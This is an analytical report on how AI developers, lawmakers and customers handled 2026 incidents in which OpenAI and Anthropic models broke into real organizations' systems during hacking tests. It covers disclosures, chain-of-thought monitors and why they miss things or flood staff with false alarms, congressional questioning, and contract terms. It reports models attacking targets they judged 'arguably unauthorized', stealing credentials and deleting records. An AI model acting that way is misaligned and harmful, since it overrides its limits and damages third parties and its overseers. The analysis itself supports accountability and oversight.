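As a publicity exercise, though, it went badly. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions in its headline. The information OpenAI published in August against its own interest is better evidence of openness. It revealed that on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, which outsiders might never have learned otherwise. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) relied on such admissions.

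Critics still found the August report thin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained almost none of the models' own words and nothing about what OpenAI employees had been thinking. The first complaint is fair for the technical report but not for the accompanying post, which quotes the agents more than a dozen times. The second is fair for both, so an outsider still can't tell why someone thought it safe to carry on in June. Forlini noticed that the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents were also missing. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were alarmed by the limits of the outside investigation as well as by the findings.

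### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing records of 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. It tried to notify the organizations on July 27, but had not yet reached one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

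In some ways this was a better first statement than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave the dates of its review, discovery and notices, so readers could see that it told the public a week after starting the search. It also admitted that the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic might have kept quiet without being found out. OpenAI was explaining an attack that its victim had already announced.

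Anthropic was less careful in what it said about the cause. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It then listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler found it helpful to compare the two disclosures but warned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

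Within six weeks, Anthropic had abandoned much of its explanation. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had taken unauthorized actions in a test where it was deliberately given internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain that case. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems. On September 9, it withdrew the July explanation and said it now thought the models had been biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs in July, when its only evidence was what the models had written in their reasoning.

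The September assessment also changed three facts:

- There had been a fourth incident, in January. The first search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the gap in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.
- The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking most of the time.
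- In one incident a model had deleted records. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but no deletion.

Anthropic warned in its July statement that details might change. That excuses missing the incident, but not the favorable comparison with OpenAI, which Anthropic could have left out until it had done the analysis. Anthropic's corrections were more explicit than OpenAI's, because it quoted its earlier position and explained why that position was wrong, but it made them in a separate document. The July 30 post itself has a correction dated August 3, which concerns only the name of the test in the OpenAI incident.

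### Would the new monitors have raised the alarm?

In its August post, OpenAI offered a new reassurance, writing that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The monitors read the reasoning that models write out as they work, known as chain of thought, and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but was not running them on these tests.

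The claim is plausible, since the agents were frank in their reasoning. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But the claim scores 1 on the previous section's scale of 0 to 4, because OpenAI holds the logs and the monitor, and designed and graded the test. For its wider review of the models' behavior, OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the conduct seen in this incident. If it tuned the monitor behind the claim in the same way, the test used conduct that the monitor had already been tuned to spot.

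OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the claim. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred. Staff would then get 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours to check at 30 minutes each. People with that workload learn to dismiss alarms. Even a correct alarm stops nothing unless staff act on it. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff, who investigated, found the message board and let the test go on.

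Anthropic ran a comparable check on its own incidents and reported that some of its newer monitors, which also read the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's written argument that nothing it was attacking was real, so a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can evidently repeat the model's mistakes. Other Anthropic safeguards would have caught the incident.

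To confirm OpenAI's claim, an outside evaluator would need a fixed copy of the monitor and the complete logs from May to July, including runs in which nothing went wrong. The evaluator could then publish the time of the first alert and the number of false alarms. Testing the same copy on incidents OpenAI hadn't studied when it built the monitor, such as Anthropic's, would show whether it detects misconduct in general or only in this case. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes of a severe alert. An unannounced drill would show whether they do.

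## Answering lawmakers: letters, briefings and testimony

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to address in their public posts about the summer's break-ins. Members of Congress then sent both companies questions, so outsiders can check the answers against them. The value of an answer also depends on who asked the question. Some lawmakers can compel a company to reply, and deliberately lying to them is a crime, but others can only request an answer.

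### How much force a question has

| Channel | Who can use it | Must the company take part? | Is a deliberate lie a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Any member | No | Usually not |
| Private meeting with a member | Any member | No | Usually not |
| Committee or subcommittee inquiry, including briefings | In practice, the majority party | Not without a subpoena | Yes |
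| Sworn testimony | A committee | Not without a subpoena | Yes, and it may also be perjury |
| Subpoena | A committee, or a chair its rules authorize | Yes | Yes |

Two letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both dated September 9, 2026, show how easily a reader can confuse these channels. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, asked seven questions and signed as a United States senator. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote as chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management and announced an investigation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wanted answers to 16 questions and records of how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity. Both letters set deadlines, but neither was a subpoena, so OpenAI could have missed the deadlines without breaking the law. A false answer to Hawley, however, would have carried far more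 legal risk than one to Blumenthal. A reader can tell such letters apart by checking the title under the signature and whether the writer invokes a committee's authority.

Companies usually answer lawmakers' letters even when they don't have to, because silence looks bad and a member with no power now may chair a committee next year.

Briefings and meetings give outsiders less to check. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing as soon as possible. They wanted to know how its models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*). Altman was also due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence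 Committee, that same week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

In a closed briefing, a company can show material it could not safely publish, and lawmakers can interrupt when an answer is vague. But if nobody publishes a record, the company can give two offices different accounts and neither will find out. A staff member who attends should write down each factual claim the same day and ask the company to confirm the list in writing.

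Closed demonstrations, such as Anthropic's briefing on its Mythos model, need particular care. A demonstration can prove that a model can do a task, but the company picks the task, and the model's success isn't evidence that the company can control it. Demonstrations can also frighten people. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has complained that Anthropic alarms people, whereas the usual worry is that companies give false comfort. Alarm may be sincere and still help a company, because it makes the model sound powerful. Lawmakers can treat alarming and reassuring claims the same way, by asking who outside the company could find out if they were wrong.

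### When a false answer is a crime

The main federal law against lying to the government is 18 U.S.C. 1001. A person who knowingly and willfully makes a false statement about something material can go to prison for up to five years, even if they were not under oath. But for statements made to Congress, the law covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and investigations and reviews conducted "pursuant to the authority of any committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress."

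This condition matters for the best-documented exchange of 2026, in which Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The lawmakers wrote as individual members, so a lie in either company's reply would probably not have broken this law. A prosecutor might argue that a member's own office is an "office of the Congress", but the phrase more naturally means a body such as the Congressional Budget Office. Other laws could still apply, for instance if the company told its investors the same lie.

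Lying in a letter to a congressional committee that is conducting an investigation can lead to a criminal conviction. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements in a letter to the congressional intelligence committees.

Perjury, under 18 U.S.C. 1621, requires an oath and a material statement that the witness does not believe. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. A lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The Court threw out his conviction because the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer. Suppose a senator asks an AI executive, "Did staff warn you that monitoring was inadequate?" and the executive replies,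 "Our staff raise concerns all the time, and we encourage it." If that reply is true, the executive has not committed perjury, even though the senator still doesn't know whether staff gave that warning.

Leaving something out is even safer for the company. The false-statements law also covers concealment, but courts have generally required that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A company can therefore answer half of a letter truthfully, skip the other half and stay within the law, so a reader will usually learn more by looking for gaps in a reply than by looking for false statements.

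### What changes in January 2027

Republicans controlled both houses through 2026, so Democrats could write letters but could not call hearings. On August 10 Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to work with the relevant committees to schedule hearings at which AI chief executives would answer questions under oath. Committee chairs, who were also Republicans, can call hearings too, although the headline of *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) claimed that only Johnson could make these hearings happen.

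Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then chair the committees, choose the witnesses and have subpoena power. Casar sits on the House oversight committee. If that committee opened an investigation and sent OpenAI the same questions he asked in August, a knowing lie in the reply could be a crime. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his inquiry will end unless a Democrat takes it up or he continues it without subpoena power.

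The new majority will still depend on others for enforcement. Defying a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanor that can bring up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The department will answer to President Trump, whose administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Congress can also go to court itself, but that can take years. Democrats will probably gain more at first from public hearings than from punishments, because refusing to answer a question on live television is more visible than declining to answer a letter.

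### Marking a reply question by question

A company can send a long, polite and factual reply that leaves out the answers that matter most. Readers can check for this by listing every question and assigning one of five marks to each.

| Mark | What the reply contains | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | A statement that settles the question | Compare it with other evidence |
| Partly answered | Some of what the lawmaker asked for | Ask for the missing part on its own |
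| Referred | A pointer to another document | Find the passage and mark that instead |
| Refused | An open "no", with or without a reason | Judge the reason, and ask who else could see the material |
| Ignored | Nothing | Ask again, in one sentence |

The first step in checking a company's answers is to split any question that contains several others. Casar's letter to OpenAI has 23 numbered questions, but these include 33 lettered parts, some of which contain two or three questions each. If a company answers seven of the eight parts about a timeline, it may have skipped the only awkward one.

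The next step is to copy the sentence that answers each question into the table. If no sentence fits, the company hasn't answered that question. It's best to do this before reading the lawmaker's verdict, because a politician who has publicly demanded answers has little incentive to say they were satisfactory.

A company can reasonably answer lawmakers by referring them to a technical report instead of copying it out. But it matters who wrote the report, because a company that refers to its own has made the claim itself, while it can later disown any mistakes in somebody else's.

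A company can make all this unnecessary by numbering its answers and stating their limits. Here is part of an invented reply:

> **Question 3.** Our models reached the internet without permission four times between May 1 and July 31. We searched every test run from that period but no training runs. **Question 4.** We will not publish the prompt, because we still use this test. We will show it to committee staff by September 30.

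The first answer is incomplete and the second is a refusal, but both make clear what is missing and what to ask for next.

### OpenAI's reply to Casar

On August 10, Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face break-in and to answer their 23 questions by August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31, five days after publishing its full technical report. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in its reply that it was developing automated shutdown, would more closely monitor the tools its models use and the steps they take, and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests.

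OpenAI had already described its work on the shutdown system in its own report before the system made headlines, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, people have to decide whether to pause a run. Only OpenAI can check its claim that it is building the system, so the claim scores 1 on the 0-to-4 scale used earlier.

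On September 2, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed nine matters that were still open. The table matches them to the numbered questions in his first letter and adds question 6, which he did not list. It is based on the lawmakers' accounts of the reply. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, links to the reply itself, so anyone can check the table's marks.

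| Request | What OpenAI supplied | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the logs | No logs | Refused |
| 1h. What data did the models take and keep? | No account of where stolen data and credentials went | Unanswered |
| 4. How often have models reached the internet without permission? | A footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", with no count | Partly answered |
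| 6. Had anyone warned the company? | No mention of two employees' warnings to executives | Ignored or incomplete |
| 7. What will prevent a repeat, and do you guarantee it? | Some steps, but no guarantee | Partly answered |
| 8d. When did monitoring systems get disconnected in earlier tests? | Nothing, in the reply or in any OpenAI document | Ignored |
| 11. How did OpenAI classify these models under its own safety framework? | No level, date or name | Unanswered |
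| 12d. What were the task prompt and the scoring incentives? | Reports that describe them but do not reproduce them | Referred, then partly answered |
| 13. How often did internal models overstep their limits in the past year? | No count | Unanswered |
| 18b. Has OpenAI found every unauthorized action? | No assurance either way | Unanswered |
| 21b. Did OpenAI tell law enforcement or any agency? | No agency named | Unclear |

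"Unanswered" marks the four cases in which Casar complains that OpenAI didn't answer, without making clear whether it refused or said nothing. In the last row, OpenAI may have told nobody, or it may have told an agency and didn't say so.

By this count, at least ten of the 23 questions lacked a full answer. Casar introduced his list with the word "include", so there may be others. OpenAI's August documents do answer some of the other questions in his letter, such as who detected the break-in first.

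In August, Casar asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. His September list left this question out, although his letter to Anthropic on the same day complained that Anthropic had not fully answered the same question. It turned out to be one of the most important. Later that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives, and in October House Democrats pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned those warnings. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about them. But a staff member who had marked all 23 questions in September would already have had a record of exactly what OpenAI had written about warnings when the story came out.

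Some of these gaps matter more than others. Casar asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat. No honest developer can promise that, and a "yes" would have been worse than no answer. He would have learned more by asking which tests OpenAI would stop after another escape, and who outside the company could confirm that they had stopped. The question about the safety framework is much better. OpenAI must know how it classified its models, and could have given the level, the date and the name of the person responsible in one sentence. The answer would also show whether the company had followed its own rules before the test began.

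### Anthropic's reply

Casar and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17 numbered questions on the same day, and it replied by the August 24 deadline. Casar judged this reply more harshly, writing that Anthropic had failed to "fully answer a majority of the questions." His specific complaints, matched to the numbered questions in his first letter, touch nine of the 17, which is a bare majority. It depends on counting a question about experiments that Anthropic had described without giving the results. Failing to "fully answer" a question can mean anything from leaving out a detail to not responding at all.

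Two of Casar's complaints don't match the original letter. He faulted Anthropic for not explaining which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, but in August he had asked more generally how it could be sure it had found everything. He also said he was repeating "question 4" when he asked whether anyone had noticed odd activity before July 23, but the original question 4 was about warnings that such an incident might happen. Readers should check lawmakers' tables as carefully as the company's answers.

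Even so, these were good questions, and two of them pointed to errors that Anthropic corrected on September 9. Casar had asked whether it had found every incident, and Anthropic then disclosed a fourth. He had also asked why it trusted the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed the internet was simulated, when its own research had shown that such reasoning often leaves out what really drives a model. Anthropic later admitted that it had been too confident. The second question worked well because it quoted Anthropic's own research, which the company could hardly dismiss as uninformed.

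The reply also contained a new assurance that the safeguards on Anthropic's released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents." Casar objected, correctly, that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. Anthropic's assurance, like OpenAI's claim about its new monitors, is based on a test that the company designed and scored itself.

In his follow-up he asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or releases until METR had finished its review. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had briefly paused its own as well. The pause applied to testing, not to training or releases, so it did not answer his question, though a hurried reader could think it did.

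### The inquiries that followed

Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behavior. The second charge is well founded because the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own report, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report". Under the marking scheme above, this response is a referral to the document Hawley was complaining about.

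Blumenthal focused on what OpenAI might not yet have disclosed. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers suggested that the company had known by June. He asked for a list of every site the agents had used and when OpenAI learned of each. He also asked when the board's safety committee had heard about the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. A company can answer these questions with names and dates, which may be checked against other people's records.

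In August, OpenAI had based a reassurance on monitors that read its models' reasoning. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Blumenthal, it acknowledged was "less monitorable". He also asked why OpenAI had released such a model weeks after the break-in came to light. That is a fair question for any developer that cites a safeguard to reassure people and then releases a product on which the safeguard works less well.

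The lawmakers' letters sometimes conflict. Casar wrote that the outside investigators could examine the period from June 26 to July 13. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed them access to only one week of data. Staff should check the investigators' own report before repeating either figure.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). If OpenAI agreed, people with technical training would examine the evidence, which few congressional offices are equipped to do.

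On October 29, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent it 11 more sets of questions, due on November 13. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. "Independent oversight" would need a definition before anyone could track the second promise. If OpenAI hires an external auditor by the end of December, as it agreed to, it could claim to have independent oversight, whether or not that is what the lawmakers meant.

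Congress keeps no central public file of companies' replies to members' letters. The August replies are public because Casar posted them. For replies due at the later deadlines, a reporter can check the members' and the company's websites and, if neither has anything, ask both sides whether a reply exists. In the European Union, officials depend less on letters, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But according to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether this duty covers an internal model like the one behind the break-in, and the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about the reports.

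### Who should see the logs

The longest-running dispute in these letters is about logs, which neither company handed over. Casar asked both to release them publicly, but there are several good reasons not to. Such logs can expose private data and unfixed flaws. A full record of the Hugging Face break-in would also contain stolen credentials and show attackers step by step what had worked. It would reveal the test too, which could then end up in later models' training data and make their scores on it meaningless. Companies also have self-interested reasons to withhold logs, since plaintiffs would read them closely and rivals could learn from the models' raw reasoning.

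Giving logs to a member of Congress privately only partly protects a company's trade secrets. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings, so the company can't sue a member who reads a trade secret aloud at a hearing. Committees have rules for handling confidential material, but they enforce those rules themselves.

The lawmakers' case rests on flaws in the companies' own accounts, and those flaws mean that another company summary won't settle much. OpenAI's first statement was misleading about who had found the break-in, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Outside investigators examined OpenAI's records, but Casar objected that the company had picked them and supervised their six days of access, and that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. The period they studied also left out May, when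 the agents first used message boards.

The time needed to review the agents' messages is a weak excuse for OpenAI not to release them. METR and Redwood counted about 70,000 messages. At one minute each, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check them all for passwords and personal data in about three weeks. The full logs are much larger, but OpenAI could release them in stages, starting with the messages.

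Casar is right that someone with legal power and technical skill should see the complete logs, but he asked for the wrong kind of release. A committee could have its own experts inspect the logs in a secure room and choose transcripts at random, so the company doesn't select the sample. The public could get an index listing each unauthorized action with its date, the model involved, the kind of system the model reached and who noticed. The index would reveal few secrets and would answer Casar's questions about how often models had overstepped their limits.

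The argument over logs has also drawn attention away from requests that are easier to answer. None of the nine items on Casar's September list requires a company to publish its logs. OpenAI could have told him in two sentences how it had classified the models and whether it had informed the police.

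## Assurances to business customers, partners and users

A business customer can refuse to sign a contract until a developer provides evidence, while a member of Congress acting alone can only ask for it. Few customers do this, and most accept a standard contract online and rely on the certificates on the developer's website. These contracts and certificates are more precise than a blog post about safety, but the precise parts are mostly about data and money, and rarely about how a model behaves.

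### What the contract promises

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 23, 2026, customers get the company's models "as is" and must judge for themselves whether the output suits their purpose. If something goes wrong, Anthropic owes at most the "Fees paid by Customer" over the past year. It does not pay for lost profits, revenue or data, even if it was negligent and the loss was foreseeable.

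Suppose a retailer pays Anthropic $10,000 a month, and after six months a model wrecks its ordering system. The retailer loses $2 million in sales and spends $300,000 on repairs. It can't recover the lost sales, and it can recover at most $60,000 for the repairs. To get even that, it must show that Anthropic broke a duty to it, which is hard when Anthropic provided the product "as is".

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* had the same twelve-month cap. OpenAI replaced that version on January 1, 2026. According to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the new version has the same cap. ConductAtlas's *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the exceptions, which include "gross negligence or willful misconduct". Anthropic's cap has an exception only for indemnities, although a court might refuse to apply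 it to deliberate wrongdoing.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claim against the customer. Both companies offer one for claims that their models infringed intellectual property, but not for claims that a model gave dangerous advice or broke into somebody's computers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity also doesn't cover products still in testing, and a customer loses it by switching off a relevant safety feature. OpenAI tells customers who use software agents, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also supervise the agents as carefully as the possible consequences require.

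A developer's usage policy, which people sometimes cite as a safeguard, lists what customers must not do, so the promise in it comes from the customer. The policy can show what the developer considers dangerous, but not how often the developer catches violations.

The most useful promises in these contracts are about data. For example, Anthropic is not allowed to train models on what business customers submit, and the 2025 OpenAI agreement allowed such training only if the customer explicitly agreed. OpenAI also warranted in that agreement that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". A buyer who wants a promise about how a service behaves could start by asking the company to describe that behavior in the documentation.

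Liability caps are ordinary in business software, and there is a fair case for them. A developer can't know whether a customer will use its model to write birthday cards or to run a pharmacy, and unlimited liability for both would make even the low-risk use very expensive. But a cap well above the standard one would give a buyer some evidence that the developer is careful, because it costs a careless developer more. If a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $5 million claim, covering it costs $50,000 a year on average. For a careless developer with a 20% chance, the same promise costs $1 million a year. A developer that agrees to a higher cap stands to lose more money if its assurances are wrong. A refusal doesn't show that the product is dangerous, since lawyers refuse such requests out of habit.

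### What the reports and certificates cover

Developers keep their security documents on a website usually called a trust portal or trust center. The public can read some of them, but customers have to log in or ask for the important ones.

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accountant tested the company's controls over customers' data during a stated period | Whether the model's behavior is safe |
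| ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 certificates | The company manages information security and privacy in an organized way | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing AI risks | Whether the risks are low |
| CSA STAR Level 1 | The company assessed its own cloud security | Whether anyone else agrees |

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, a licensed accountant examines a company's controls and gives an opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of its accounts. The report "is not a certification", as Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. It can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Two companies with the same SOC 2 badge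 may therefore have been examined on different subjects.

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest report covers the first four. It leaves out processing integrity, which is about whether a system processes information completely and accurately. Of the five, that would come closest to addressing a buyer's question about whether the product works properly, but even examining it would not test whether a model lies or disobeys.

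OpenAI's report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, so it ends eleven days before the company's models began breaking into Hugging Face. Some warning signs appeared in May and June, but in internal tests. The examination covers the API, through which customers' software reaches the models, and the business versions of ChatGPT, so the accountants probably had no reason to look at those tests. A clean report would therefore be consistent with everything that went wrong. Buyers can ask for a bridge letter, in which management describes any changes since the report period ended, but no auditor checks the letter.

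Scope can also vary between products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of three sets of security and privacy controls each of eight business products meets. Two of the products meet only two of the sets. The free version of ChatGPT isn't on the list.

A buyer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether a developer's decisions about risk were good, though the standard sounds closer to what a worried buyer wants because it is about AI. ISO, which co-publishes the standard, describes it as requirements for an "Artificial Intelligence Management System". A company must identify risks, assess their impact, deal with them and keep improving how it does so. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on an organization's practices with the EU's AI Act, which concerns the safety of individual systems. A developer could follow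 a sound procedure, decide that it was acceptable to test a hacking agent with some safeguards off, write down its reasons and keep its certificate. The certificate is still worth having, since a company with no procedure at all is worse.

Some of the wording on these websites is generous. OpenAI writes on its *Security & privacy* page that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products, but the badge for the same item reads "Self-Assessment".

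The reliability of even a real SOC 2 report depends on who signed it. Pawlicki warns of vendors that allegedly promise clean results in advance and get an accountant who did none of the work to sign a standard text. The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about one such vendor. Nothing connects OpenAI or Anthropic with this. A buyer should read the report rather than rely on the badge, and check the accountant's name, the dates, the products covered and any controls that failed. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made these reports confidential, so a buyer who finds a problem in one can't publish it. On the earlier scale of 0 to 4, claims backed only by such a report score 2.

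### What a buyer can ask for

The standard terms already give customers some rights to notice, audits and exit, and these are a reasonable place to start negotiating.

| Right | Anthropic's standard terms | OpenAI's standard terms | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 48 hours of learning of a breach of personal data | "Without undue delay" after learning of one | A fixed deadline that also covers misconduct by models |
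| Audit | Of data controls, normally once a year, at the customer's expense | The same, but only as far as data protection law requires | Safety test results for the exact model supplied |
| Exit | At any time, with notice | For serious breach, or soon after certain updates (2025 version) | Exit without penalty after a serious incident |

The notice duties come from Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which are parts of the main contracts. Anthropic's fixed 48-hour deadline is better for the customer, but it has two large gaps. It covers only personal data, so the theft of a customer's secret designs might not trigger it. It also starts only when Anthropic becomes aware of the breach. OpenAI did not realize for a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a deadline of this kind would not have started during that week.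 A deadline cannot make up for poor detection, so a buyer should also ask what the developer monitors and who reads the alerts.

Customers' audit rights are narrower than they look, because the audits check how the company handles data. Anthropic requires the customer to agree the scope and date with it in advance. OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead of allowing an audit, where the law permits. A bank that uses this right to ask whether a model resists manipulation will probably be told that the question is out of scope.

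A customer's right to leave can depend on details that are easy to miss. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could leave if an update materially weakened security, but only by giving notice within five business days of the update, even if it learned of the update later. ConductAtlas quotes a similar five-day limit from the current version for updates that reduce what the service can do, but that limit runs from when the customer receives notice. Customers with a minimum spending commitment may also want to check what they would owe if they left. Under the 2025 version, the whole unpaid amount fell due at once unless the customer was leaving because of OpenAI's breach.

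A buyer with some bargaining power could propose a clause like this invented one:

> The supplier will tell the customer within 72 hours of learning that a model it supplies to the customer, or an unreleased version of that model, has entered any system without permission. The notice will give the date, the model and the safeguards that failed. The customer may then end this contract within 60 days and owes nothing for the unused period.

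A developer would object to "any system", and might reasonably offer "any system outside the supplier's control". It would also want confidentiality while it contacted victims. Even with both changes, the customer would be much better off than under the standard terms. The two sides have to put whatever they agree in a signed document rather than rely on a salesperson's email about safety, because under Anthropic's terms only a signed document or Anthropic's own updates can change the contract.

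A small company will get none of this and will have to accept the standard terms or find another supplier. It can still limit the damage agents could do by giving them access only to systems it can restore from a backup.

### How affected companies found out in July

The companies that OpenAI's models attacked in July had even less protection than OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's duty to give notice applies to data it processes for a customer. Hugging Face's data was on its own systems, so this duty did not entitle Hugging Face to notice.

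Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, but it needed to know who the intruders were. OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but only as a Hugging Face customer asking about its own data. Official contact about the cause began around July 20, according to ITPro, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, then met OpenAI's executives and asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. OpenAI's August report gave some of those details.

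Modal Labs, a New York company that runs other firms' software on its servers, had to reassure its own customers. According to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the OpenAI model had exploited vulnerable code that a customer had written. He stressed that Modal's platform was "not compromised in any way." That may well be right, and it matters to Modal's other customers, but the assurance covers only the platform and not the code that customers run on it.

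Hosting companies could protect themselves better in future by requiring customers to report intrusions by their agents. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could use its terms of use to require any customer whose agents enter an account or server without permission to report it within a day of finding out. This would make notice mandatory instead of voluntary, though it wouldn't have helped before July 20, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know.

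### When the customer sees the developer as the risk

Developers can change a model after selling it, which lets them fix faults and stop misuse. Most customers welcome this, but the Pentagon came to see it as a threat. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

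The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This concern has some merit, because an army that has built a model into its planning can't easily tell whether an update has made the model less helpful for some purposes, and a supplier with strong views about those purposes has a motive to make such a change. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The company had also stated its limits openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

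Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about influence. The Next Web reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

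The government's argument is too broad. It makes every developer that can influence its models through remote updates a risk, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. A developer's promise not to tamper with a model would score 1, because only the developer could tell if it broke the promise. A better safeguard is for the customer to run a fixed copy on its own machines and test each update before installing it. This deals with the danger whatever the supplier thinks about weapons.

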